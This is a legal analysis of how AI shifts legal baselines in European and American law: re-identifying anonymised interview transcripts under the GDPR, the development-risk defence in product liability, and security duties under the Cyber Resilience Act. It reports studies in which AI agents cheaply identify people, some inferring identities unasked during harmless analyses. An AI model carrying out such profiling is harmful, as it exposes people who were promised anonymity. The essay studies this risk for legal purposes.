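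*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in December, makes the most direct comparison with human labour. Agents and professional investigators answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, and the agents did as well at an eighteenth of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the amounts at $16 and nearly $300. The study bears on another factor in the legal test, the additional information that an attacker can obtain. One agent worked out a volunteer's street address from the name of the family's email domain, although the volunteer believed that no website recorded it. The study does not measure how often an agent can name an unknown speaker, because the people being researched were already known.

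Accidental identification has also become more plausible. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix experiment with general-purpose agents given only plain-language instructions. According to Wen and Li's summary, it also showed that agents can infer someone's identity during an apparently harmless analysis, without being asked for a name. A data holder who trusts every recipient to behave well would overlook that possibility.

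Standard redaction offers limited protection against re-identification. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 synthetic interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker. Software that masks names, places and organisations reduced the models' average success rate from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85 per cent of the transcripts. Most of the clues were ordinary phrases that such software does not mask, such as a job description next to a project and a period of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34 per cent but made the interviews partly untrue. Some models flagged the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors.

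An instruction to respect privacy reduced correct answers to 22 per cent. But in more than a third of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already found it. An attacker who controls the instructions would leave this one out anyway.

The evidence from medicine is more reassuring. Maier (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, describes tests of fifteen detection programs on clinical free text and concludes that pseudonymisation becomes very safe when enough of them work together. This result probably differs from the one for interviews because the texts are different. A discharge letter identifies the patient mainly through names, dates and numbers, which software can find, and most treatment leaves no public trace for an agent to discover. A scientist's account of a project, however, can often be matched to a published paper. The results for hospital letters are therefore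 a poor guide to the risk for interviews, and vice versa.

### A set of transcripts from 2022

Suppose a European university interviewed 60 researchers about their working habits and put the transcripts online in May 2022. Staff removed names, employers and paper titles, and destroyed the list of participants. If the university had kept the list, the transcripts would have remained personal data in its hands. The participants had agreed only to the release of anonymous transcripts.

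In 2022, an outsider trying to identify a speaker would have had to understand the field, search the literature and compare candidates by hand. This could take hours for each transcript and might not identify anyone. The language models sold to the public at the time could not search the web. The university had a good case that identification would take disproportionate effort, unless a project was so unusual that any colleague would recognise it.

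By December 2025 that argument no longer worked for a transcript describing a project that had led to a publication, because Li's experiment showed that cheap consumer products could match the two. The legal answer for these transcripts therefore changed by then at the latest, and possibly some months earlier. The timing depends on when people had the means to make the match and were reasonably likely to use them. Li's publication is evidence of that, but its date has no legal significance of its own.

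The other transcripts have no comparable date. A participant who spoke only in general terms about email and meetings may still be anonymous today. But if 3.4 per cent of the transcripts were identifiable, as in Wen and Li's search, about two of the university's 60 participants could be identified. Because the university does not know which ones, it would have to treat the whole collection as personal data.

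A transcript can also become identifiable without any progress in AI. Li points out that some scientists had described papers still under review, and anyone could match those papers to the transcripts once a journal published them. The university could have foreseen this in 2022. It is less clear that it should have foreseen cheap search agents, although releasing the transcripts on the internet with no end date gave it reason to look many years ahead.

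The university could test the transcripts itself by running an agent on all 60, which would cost at most $240 at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid. It would first need a legal ground, because a successful test would link an interview to a named person. Staff could not confirm a match because the list of participants is gone, and a failure would show only that this agent had failed. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 suggests how soon a negative result can go out of date.

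Other people are less likely to discover the change. The participants have no reason to think about an interview they gave years ago, and a stranger who has identified one of them has little reason to report it. A data protection authority would probably examine the file only after a complaint or a news story. The university may well learn of the problem from an academic who happens to choose its dataset, as Anthropic did from Li one day after releasing its own.

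Consent is another way to deal with the risk. In its reply to Li, Anthropic said that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Such consent, if valid, means the data does not need to be anonymous. The university in the example promised anonymity, so it has no such consent. It can take the transcripts down, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

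### Does a trained model hold personal data?

If a model can identify from memory who wrote an unsigned review, the model itself may contain personal data. The GDPR would then apply to the model as well as to the text it was trained on, which would affect anyone who stores or runs the model. The Irish data protection authority asked its European colleagues in September 2024 whether models can contain personal data, when the national authorities had no common position.

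According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and authorities have to decide case by case. Training may leave personal information "absorbed" in the parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Holding that information as statistical relationships instead of readable records does not make the model anonymous. Some models are automatically not anonymous, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice.

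Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used in training, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data from the parameters or obtain it by querying the model, intentionally or not. That likelihood is again judged by the means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB expects authorities to demand more of a model that anyone can use than of one open only to a company's employees.

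The 2026 experiments make it harder to argue that large general-purpose models pass this test. In Wen and Li's study, three open-weight models identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the synthetic interviewees with web search turned off. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 was right 87 per cent of the time when it reported confidence of at least 25 per cent. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 per cent of stories by authors it reported knowing well, but of less than 2 per cent of texts by people it reported not knowing, so the inference evidently depends on what it had learned about them. A developer would therefore have a weak case in replying that naming an author is a fresh inference about a text supplied by the user, and that the model does not store the answer. An answer that depends on what the model learned about a person relates to a person in the training data, which is what the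 EDPB's test is about.

A finding that a model holds personal data would not make the model unlawful, but the developer would need a legal basis and would have to respect people's rights, including the right to object. A company that uses somebody else's model would have to make an appropriate check that the developer had not trained it unlawfully. If the developer could show that the finished model was anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running it, even if the training had broken the law. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity. They need documentation to support the claim, and if an authority cannot confirm from it that the safeguards were effective, the authority may find that the developer breached the duty to demonstrate compliance.

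A model's classification can also change after its release. The EDPB warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It also tells authorities to follow the most recent European guidance on anonymisation. In 2024 that was the 2014 opinion, and it will be the guidelines now in draft once the EDPB adopts them. Methods for extracting information from an open-weight model improve after publication, even though its parameters stay the same. A firm that downloaded a model in good faith could later turn out to hold personal data about people it has never heard of, and deleting those people's posts from the internet would not remove the data from the firm's copy.

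## The state-of-the-art defence in product liability

EU law judges a product by what people could know on the day it first went on sale. This has protected producers better than holders of anonymous files, which can become personal data while stored on a server. AI can still make the law stricter for each new generation of products. For products sold from 9 December 2026, later knowledge will also count if the maker can still update them.

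Since 1985, producers in the EU have been strictly liable for defective products under Directive 85/374. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Member states agreed on these rules after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. The victims struggled to win compensation because a negligence claim required them to show what the company should have done differently, and the company held most of the evidence.

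The European Commission's first proposal extended strict liability to dangers that nobody knew about. The Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, objected in 1979 that insurance against unforeseeable risks would probably be expensive, which could inhibit innovation. The Commission replied later that year that without such liability the consumer would have to "bear the risk of the unknown". The final text was a compromise. Under Article 7(e), a producer is not liable if he proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, when he put the product into circulation, did not make it possible to discover the defect, but member states could leave this defence out of their own law.

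Lawyers also call the state-of-the-art defence the development-risk defence. The term "state of the art" is misleading if it suggests ordinary industry practice, because the defence uses a standard closer to the strictest of the three in the Kalkar decision.

### Knowledge that a producer could reach

The United Kingdom worded its version of the defence more generously to producers than the Directive did. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer had a defence if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a firm could rely on the usual precautions in its industry. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action because British courts could still interpret the Act in line with the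 Directive, and the Commission had cited no British judgment that did otherwise.

The Court also explained that a producer has to meet an objective test, so it does not matter what the particular firm knew or what others in its industry usually did. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in any field, but it counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The Court acknowledged that accessibility would be difficult to interpret and left the problem to national courts.

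Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had illustrated the difficulty by comparing two hypothetical studies of the same defect. An American researcher publishes one in an international English-language journal, and an academic in Manchuria publishes the other in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to hold a European producer liable because of the Manchurian study, since the place of publication, the language and the journal's circulation all affect whether a producer has a realistic chance of learning about a study. But he considered a risk foreseeable if a single scientist had given an accessible warning that the product might be dangerous, even if everyone else in the field disagreed.

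### Known dangers and undetectable defects

The High Court of Justice applied this test in England in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or other blood products since March 1988. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood transmitted this disease, which they then called non-A, non-B hepatitis. There was no test for the virus itself for part of the period after March 1988, and routine screening began in the UK only in September 1991.

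The blood authorities argued that Article 7(e) protected them if no accessible knowledge would have allowed them to find the virus in the particular bag. The claimants replied that the defence was for unknown risks, and this risk was known. Mr Justice Burton agreed with the claimants. In his view, once accessible information has revealed a risk, a producer who keeps supplying the product does so at his own risk. It makes no difference that he cannot tell which items are affected, or even that he is legally obliged to supply them, and he can insure against the claims.

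In deciding whether the blood was defective, Burton also refused to consider whether the authorities could have avoided the infections. Patients were entitled to expect clean blood, and nobody had publicly warned them that it might be infected. Considering possible precautions would have brought back the arguments about fault that strict liability was meant to remove.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view of a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a crack. The defence failed because the danger of reusable bottles filled with fizzy drinks was already known, even though the producer could not have found the crack in that bottle.

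The defence did succeed in a Dutch case, *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, summarised by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). A heart patient had received blood from a donor who had apparently caught HIV so recently that no test could yet detect it. The Amsterdam court considered the blood defective because the public did not know of the remaining risk, which the blood foundation put at one in a million. But the court accepted the defence because detecting the virus at that stage was scientifically impossible. BIICL's commentary describes this as a mistake, since the defence should depend on whether anyone could know of the risk, not on whether anyone could avoid it.

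In 2000, an Australian court also dismissed a claim over oysters that carried hepatitis A. People knew that oysters could carry the virus, but nobody could have discovered it in those particular oysters. Burton did not follow this decision, partly because under the Australian statute the defence depends on whether anyone could discover "that defect", a phrase that more clearly means the defect in the item sold.

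Burton's reading fits the purpose of the law better. A blood service knows that it will infect a few patients and can spread the cost over all its users, whereas a patient can do neither. The choice of reading also determines which advances in technology narrow the defence. If the defence covers known risks, it narrows as tests of individual items improve, but if it covers only unknown risks, it narrows as dangers become easier to discover.

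### A longer period of responsibility

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither directive, because the old one covers only products from before 9 December. A correction published in May 2026 fixed this. The new directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

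Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence and adds the word "objective". A recital in the Council of the EU's published text confirms the main points of the 1997 judgment, that courts should look to the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the producer knew.

The main change is to the time at which a court assesses knowledge, which may now be when the product went on the market or "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises software updates, or is merely able to supply them. Announcing the end of support may therefore not end this period if the company could still send an update.

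Because Article 11(1)(e) uses the word "or", a manufacturer could argue that it need only prove that the defect was undiscoverable either at the time of sale or while the product was under its control, and would naturally choose the time of sale. That reading would make the reference to control almost useless. It also fits badly with Article 7, under which a court judges whether a product is defective as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than the sale. The recital refers only to the period of control. A manufacturer that can update its product will therefore probably have to prove that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period.

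The baseline moves only for a limited time. An injured person's right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. An update restarts this period only if it substantially modifies the product, because the law then treats the product as essentially new. A product is also not defective merely because a better version comes out later, so a company need not bring every old device up to the standard of its latest one.

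The new Directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, although other EU laws do. But it limits manufacturers' separate defence that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. They can still use it if they supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

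### National choices

Member states have to write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026. By September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith. Another twelve had prepared drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest advanced. Seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft. The lawyers found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

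Most of the drafts keep the development-risk defence. Finland, which has long excluded it, will continue to do so. Hungary does not allow it for medicines that patients used as instructed, and Germany keeps an existing exception for genetically engineered products. *Transposition Time* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that the Dutch draft retains the defence. A Dutch court could therefore face the question from the HIV case again.

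States that already exclude the defence may keep doing so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must apply only to particular categories of products, serve a public interest and go no further than necessary. The state must also wait up to six months so that the Commission can comment. For example, a government worried about undiscoverable defects in medical software could try to exclude the defence for that category, but not for all products.

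A company may be liable in Finland for a defect that the state-of-the-art defence could excuse in Germany. In a country without the defence, advances in AI do not change this part of the law, because the producer is already liable for unknown defects.

### When an AI could have put the pieces together

Tesauro's Manchurian study would be much easier to find today. An AI agent can search regional journals as well as international ones, and software can translate the study in seconds. If the journal is online, a European manufacturer has a realistic chance of learning about the defect. Under Tesauro's approach, the study may therefore have become accessible without a change in the law, which is a silent shift. The gain would be smaller under Burton's approach. He suggested that the exception might cover unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory, which implies that publication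 matters more than language or distance. No search tool can find a report that only a competitor has, so AI does not make such research accessible under either approach.

The defence is harder to apply when published facts imply that a product is dangerous but nobody has stated it. One paper might report that a plastic coating breaks down at 70 degrees, and a manual might show that a heater with that coating reaches 75. Nobody has connected the two, but an AI agent asked to review the heater's design would do so within an hour. Neither the 1997 judgment nor the new Directive settles whether such a danger was discoverable.

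The wording of Article 11(1)(e) gives claimants a good argument, because the defence fails if existing knowledge made it possible to discover the defect, even if nobody had done so. Engineers have always discovered defects by combining facts, and a court would be unlikely to excuse a firm because no article had combined facts from two pages of a standard textbook. The purpose of the law supports the same result, since a manufacturer can pay for a search before it sells the heater and insure against what the search misses, while the buyer cannot realistically do either.

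Manufacturers can reply that the European Court of Justice referred to knowledge of which a producer "is presumed to have been informed". A firm can be presumed to have read a paper, but it is odd to presume that it was informed of a conclusion nobody had reached. An AI system may also produce far more warnings than anyone can use. Suppose that a review of the heater lists 400 possible faults, three of which are real. If appearing on such a list makes a defect discoverable, almost every defect will be discoverable, and the defence that lawmakers kept in 2024 will rarely apply.

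Hindsight makes this worse. After a fire, the claimant's expert knows to ask a model about the coating and will readily get the answer that it was dangerous. That answer does not show what the manufacturer would have found by using a model before the fire, when it did not know which of a thousand components to ask about.

A sensible middle position would treat a danger as discoverable if a competent reviewer, using the tools on the market at the time of sale, would have identified it without being told what to look for and would have had reason to take it seriously. A court could partly test this by having an expert give a model from that time only the sources then available, ask it repeatedly to review the design, and record how often the real defect appeared near the top of its list. The expert would need the old model, which would be easier to obtain if it was open-weight, and would have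 to reconstruct the original sources because the web would have changed.

The manufacturer has the burden of proof, so it has good reason to keep dated records of its own reviews. The records would not establish the defence by themselves, because the test is objective. A firm that searched carefully and missed the danger is still liable if others could have found it, and so is a firm that avoided searching.

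It is unclear how cost affects the defence. The defence does not mention it, and the 1997 judgment refers to access but not to price. Tesauro's reference to reasonableness might help a manufacturer that could have found a danger only by spending millions on computing, but that argument weakens as searches get cheaper. A manufacturer could also object that the only model able to find the defect was kept by its developer for internal use. That objection seems stronger, because such a model resembles Burton's example of research locked in a company's laboratory.

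### Reading and testing

The Directive does not directly require manufacturers to look for defects, either by reading what others have found or by testing their products. But "scientific and technical knowledge" includes knowledge of testing methods, so a manufacturer risks losing the defence if a known method would have revealed the defect, even if nobody had used it.

This matters most for software. No journal describes the fault in a thermostat's code, and the manufacturer may be the only one who has the code. If AI tools on the market in 2027 would find the fault when run on that code, the technical knowledge needed to discover it exists. The manufacturer could hardly argue that keeping its own code secret made the defect inaccessible.

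Combining this with the court decisions gives four situations.

| | A known test would have revealed the defect | No known test would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was known | The defence fails | It fails under the English and German decisions, but succeeded in Amsterdam |
| The risk was unknown | It probably fails | It succeeds |

It is least certain whether the defence applies when a risk was unknown but a test for it was available. Simon Whittaker, an academic lawyer whose 1985 article Burton considered, thought the defence would apply if nobody could test a drug for an effect because there was no reason to suspect it. This makes sense when each test is a long clinical trial and nobody can run one for every imaginable harm. It is less persuasive for software, because an automated tool can check a whole program for many kinds of faults without anyone suspecting a particular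 one.

AI will therefore probably narrow the defence more for some products than for others. It can suggest what a drug trial should look for, but reading existing data faster will not reveal a side effect that appears only after fifteen years of use and is not yet in that data. Manufacturers of medicines may keep much of their protection, while software companies may lose most of theirs.

Companies that sell AI products face a further difficulty if courts follow Burton, who defined the defect broadly. For him, it was enough that people knew donated blood could be infected, even though nobody knew which bags were. People already know that language models sometimes give false advice. Under his approach, if a medical chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, its manufacturer could not rely on the defence merely because that particular answer was unpredictable. The manufacturer would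 try to describe the defect more narrowly, for instance as an unusual interaction between two updates. The result may depend on which description the court accepts.

Faster analysis can also help defendants. Under Article 10(4), a court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, especially because of technical complexity, and has shown that it is likely. The claimant can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The difficulty could easily be excessive when a human expert needed months to understand thousands of pages of test results, but if an AI agent can analyse them in a day, a manufacturer may argue that the claimant no longer needs the presumption. The same technology would then make both the manufacturer's defence and the claimant's presumption harder to use. The draft laws in Finland and Sweden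 leave out the word "excessive", as Lanphear and colleagues point out, so claimants there might keep the presumption for longer, though it is doubtful whether the Directive allows this variation.

### The American comparison

In the United States, state law mainly governs product liability. Many states use some version of a test from the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. Under this test, a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states instead judge a design by the safety consumers expect, or combine the two approaches.

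The claimant usually has to prove that such a design was practical at the time of sale. Courts weigh the design's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness and appearance. In the hepatitis case, by contrast, Burton refused to consider what the producer could have done differently. When a danger is known but nobody can design it out at a reasonable price, a European producer may therefore be liable for the resulting injuries, whereas an American producer will generally win under the alternative-design test.

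AI is likely to affect the American test by making alternative designs cheaper to find. Under the *Restatement*, expert evidence can be enough without a working prototype. A claimant's expert who could once afford to develop one alternative could now use software to generate and simulate hundreds. Manufacturers can use the same tools to show that the alternatives would have created other dangers. However, if a court accepts designs that only a later AI model could have produced, it will wrongly be judging the product by technology developed after its sale.

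### One defect in three batteries

A company sells a home battery whose software slightly overcharges the cells in cold rooms. Over several winters this damages a coating inside the cells and can start a fire. In 2020 nobody knew about the effect, and no available test would have revealed it. In 2024 a small regional journal published a Korean-language study of the coating. By the start of 2027, an ordinary AI agent asked to review the battery's design would find the study and recognise the danger. In 2028 three of the batteries catch fire, all in countries that keep the defence.

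The company sold the first battery in 2020 and cannot update it. The 1985 Directive applies, so only what was known in 2020 counts. The company has a defence, and the owner bears the loss unless insurance or another legal claim covers it.

The second battery is identical but went on the market in March 2027, so the new Directive applies. In 1997, the company might have argued that a study in a regional Korean journal was inaccessible. That argument is weak when a simple search would have found and translated the study, so the defence probably fails.

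The company also sold the third battery in 2020, but has updated its software every few months since then. It could have lowered the charging limit remotely at any time after the danger became discoverable. The company probably still has the defence, because the 1985 Directive continues to apply to products from before 9 December 2026, and the relevant time under Article 7(e) is when the producer put the battery into circulation. The owner could try to prove negligence under national law, or argue that an update from 2027 or later had turned the battery into a substantially modified product under the new rules. A routine update that did not change the charging limit would be unlikely to meet that test.

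The result would be different for a battery that the company first sold in 2027 and continued to update. Suppose it caught fire in 2032 because of another defect, which nobody could have discovered until 2030. If the company could have sent an update after 2030, it would probably lose the defence. A competitor whose battery had the same defect but no internet connection would keep the defence, although its customers could not receive a remote repair. The extended period therefore gives manufacturers a reason to fix dangers they discover after the sale, but also a reason to sell products they cannot update.

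## Security duties tied to the state of the art

Product liability law applies after someone has been harmed, but security laws impose duties earlier. Most of them require "appropriate" or "reasonable" security without listing specific measures. AI raises the level of security these standards require, because the same tools help engineers find software flaws and help attackers exploit them.

### Appropriate measures and reasonable care

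Article 32 of the GDPR requires anyone who handles personal data to take technical and organisational measures that provide security appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and serious the harm to people would be. The article gives examples, including encryption and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate".

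The state of the art is only one factor in these security duties, so a hairdresser may lawfully protect an appointment book with much less than the best security on the market. Under the German Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, a plant that fell short of the latest science could not get a licence. Weaker security is usually justified by the cost of anything better. Once a precaution that used to take a specialist two weeks costs a few hundred euros, a company that still goes without it needs a reason other than cost.

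In December 2023, the CJEU held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21) that a successful attack does not prove that security measures were inadequate. Hackers had obtained data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. But the Court held that the agency had to prove its measures were adequate, and told national courts to examine the substance of those measures. A company that decided against an available tool should be able to explain why.

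In the United States, negligence law serves much of the same purpose by requiring reasonable care. A commentary published in August 2026 by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, traces the idea to *Claflin v. Meyer*, a case about a burgled warehouse. The owner was liable for the theft only if he had taken less care than a prudent person would take of his own property.

A defendant cannot always excuse a missing precaution by showing that nobody else in the industry took it, as a federal appeals court in New York held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug company supplied them. Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy anyway,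 because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts ultimately decide which precautions are required.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the underlying reasoning as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

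*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose a breach would cost a software company and its customers $2 million, and a yearly code review by human experts would cut the chance of one by two percentage points. The review is worth $40,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, the company may skip it. If an AI scan achieves as much for $15,000, including the time staff spend checking and repairing what it finds, skipping the scan is negligent. Attackers' use of AI affects the other side of the formula. If it raises the benefit of a review to six percentage points, even the human experts are worth their fee.

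Courts rarely have such figures, and a jury may not reason this way. The formula still shows why a defendant cannot rely indefinitely on an old assessment that a precaution was too expensive.

### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including apps that customers install but generally not websites they only visit. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess the risks of such a product and, on the basis of that assessment, put it on the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". They must also deal with flaws that emerge later, normally for at least five years.

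A reporting duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send them a fuller notification. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer has 14 days to submit its final report. The duty extends to products that were already on the market, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5 per cent of turnover. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duty continues even after the manufacturer no longer has to supply fixes.

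The ban on known exploitable flaws applies when a product goes on the market, so it affects software and physical goods differently. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a version of a program goes on the market only once, when the manufacturer first supplies it, however many times it is downloaded later. For physical goods, EU product law generally treats each unit separately. A router built in 2030 to a 2028 design must therefore be free of the exploitable flaws known in 2030, while someone who downloads a 2028 program in 2030 must rely on the manufacturer's duty to handle flaws after release.

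Cost matters less under the CRA than under the GDPR. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) reports that cost, commercial strategy and a company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons to leave a known vulnerability unfixed under the European Commission's CRA guidance, published on 27 July 2026. A manufacturer may delay a repair briefly if, for instance, a slightly later release would fix several flaws at once.

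What counts as "exploitable" can also change without any amendment to the law. The CRA defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. Manufacturers keep lists of minor flaws that they consider harmless because using them would take too much skill or would achieve nothing alone. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns in a July paper on frontier AI that such flaws are no longer safe to ignore, since attackers can chain them into a working attack. A manufacturer could therefore lawfully leave a known flaw unfixed for years, then be barred from selling the next unit because AI has made the flaw usable.

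### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used AI models, and that OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did.

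If so, the lead was short. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out. Several security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). In November PHP fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities, including one left by an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

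Programmers had been able to inspect PHP's public source code for three decades, so the October audits are good evidence that AI can find serious flaws that ordinary review has missed. They are much weaker evidence of what a typical company would get from a scan, since a court applying Hand's formula would also want to know the price and the number of false alarms.

An unnamed company told ENISA that it had catalogued about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. With tools based on frontier AI, the number then rose to about 500 a day. This is a single company's account, but it suggests that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, repair it and check that the repair does not break anything else.

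### Must a company scan its code with AI?

No court or regulator appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 that a company broke the law by failing to use AI to look for vulnerabilities. The closest official statements are guidance. ENISA's July paper calls for companies to build defensive AI tools into software development, but the agency presents this as its own view, not as an obligation. In its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission (2026) described existing EU legislation as robust to technological change if implemented effectively. Freshfields concludes that the summer's documents create no new duties but raise expectations.

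The Commission's guidance on the CRA comes closest to an answer. Manufacturers must apply "effective and regular" tests throughout the support period, and Orrick reports that mechanically repeating the same tests is not enough. Manufacturers must review whether new threats or vulnerabilities require updated tests, and they should test as often as the risk warrants. The guidance does not mention a particular tool for these tests and does not bind the courts. But if attackers routinely use AI to find flaws that a manufacturer's older tests miss, it is hard to see how those tests could still be effective.

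American lawyers give similar advice, though they have less legal text to rely on. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Skadden expects that regulators will seldom accept companies taking weeks to install fixes, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission considers whether security keeps pace with threats. The EACCNY commentary also says that reasonable care changes over time, but that it probably does not require every company to buy the most advanced AI tools.

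Enforcement has so far concentrated on older kinds of security failure. In October 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million under the UK GDPR over a 2023 breach. Among other things, Capita had taken 58 hours to respond properly to a security alert and had tested some systems only when they first went into service. Mistakes like these are enough for a company to lose its case, without any need to consider AI.

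A company's security duty probably depends on whether it writes software or only uses it. An online shop that runs PHP has no duty to audit PHP, just as a tug owner had no duty to forecast the weather. The shop's duty is to install the fix quickly. Even that was hard in October, when InfoQ found operators struggling to establish whether they were affected and whether the fix had arrived. The shop also could not have installed the fix during the four days before its release. This will be a common problem. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites an estimate that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a fix exists. For a company that only uses software, appropriate security increasingly means limiting what an intruder can reach.

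A company that sells widely used software is in a weaker position. It has the code, it can spread the cost of a scan over all its customers, and flaws in its software put all of them at risk. The analogy with *The T.J. Hooper* is close if suitable tools are on sale, affordable and reasonably reliable. By the end of 2026 the first two conditions are largely met for ordinary code, and the PHP audits support the third. After a serious breach, such a vendor would already have difficulty defending its failure to try an AI scan.

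Using the tools carries risks too. Security Boulevard (2026) predicts that claimants will call companies negligent for relying on automated scanning they cannot explain, and points out that an automatic repair may corrupt a database or disable a medical device. These risks are a good reason to have people check the repairs, but not to give up scanning.

### What a manufacturer knows

Suppose a lock company releases a smart lock in 2028 without scanning its software. A €50 scan would have revealed a flaw that lets strangers open the door, but nobody has run one. The company has sold a product with a "known" vulnerability only if "known" includes flaws it could easily have found.

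On the natural reading, a flaw that nobody has looked for is not a known vulnerability. In the March 2026 draft of its guidance, the Commission regarded a vulnerability as known if a public database listed it, if reliable media had prominently reported it, or if the manufacturer had private information about it, such as a researcher's warning or the results of its own tests. The state-of-the-art defence in product liability instead depends on what it was possible to discover, so the lock company might have to compensate a burgled customer even if it had not breached the ban.

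On its own, the ban would give a manufacturer a reason not to look for flaws. Other duties in the CRA weaken that incentive. The company must assess the lock's risks and design it to an appropriate level of security, and a lock that any buyer can defeat for €50 is unlikely to meet that requirement. After release, the company must also test the lock effectively, and any flaw the tests reveal becomes a known one. The company must report a flaw to the authorities only once it is aware that attackers are exploiting it, so finding one in a scan does not by itself require a report.

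Hundreds of warnings from a scan do not amount to hundreds of known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Commission's draft allowed the manufacturer a limited time to confirm whether a reported flaw is real and affects its product. The manufacturer needs to use that time, because if it files the warnings away unchecked and an attacker later exploits one of the flaws, the scan results will be evidence against it.

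The set of "known" vulnerabilities could still grow in practice, even if the law does not extend the term to "knowable" ones. Outsiders can scan a product as easily as its manufacturer can, and the vulnerabilities they find may soon appear in public databases. As more people scan, manufacturers will be treated as knowing about more of the vulnerabilities they could have found themselves.

### Small firms

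Small companies are less able to meet a rising baseline, and the law gives them limited relief. Article 32 lets a company consider cost, but its security must also match the risk to the people whose data it holds, so a two-doctor clinic with psychiatric records has to protect them well. The CRA exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but not from the ban on known flaws.

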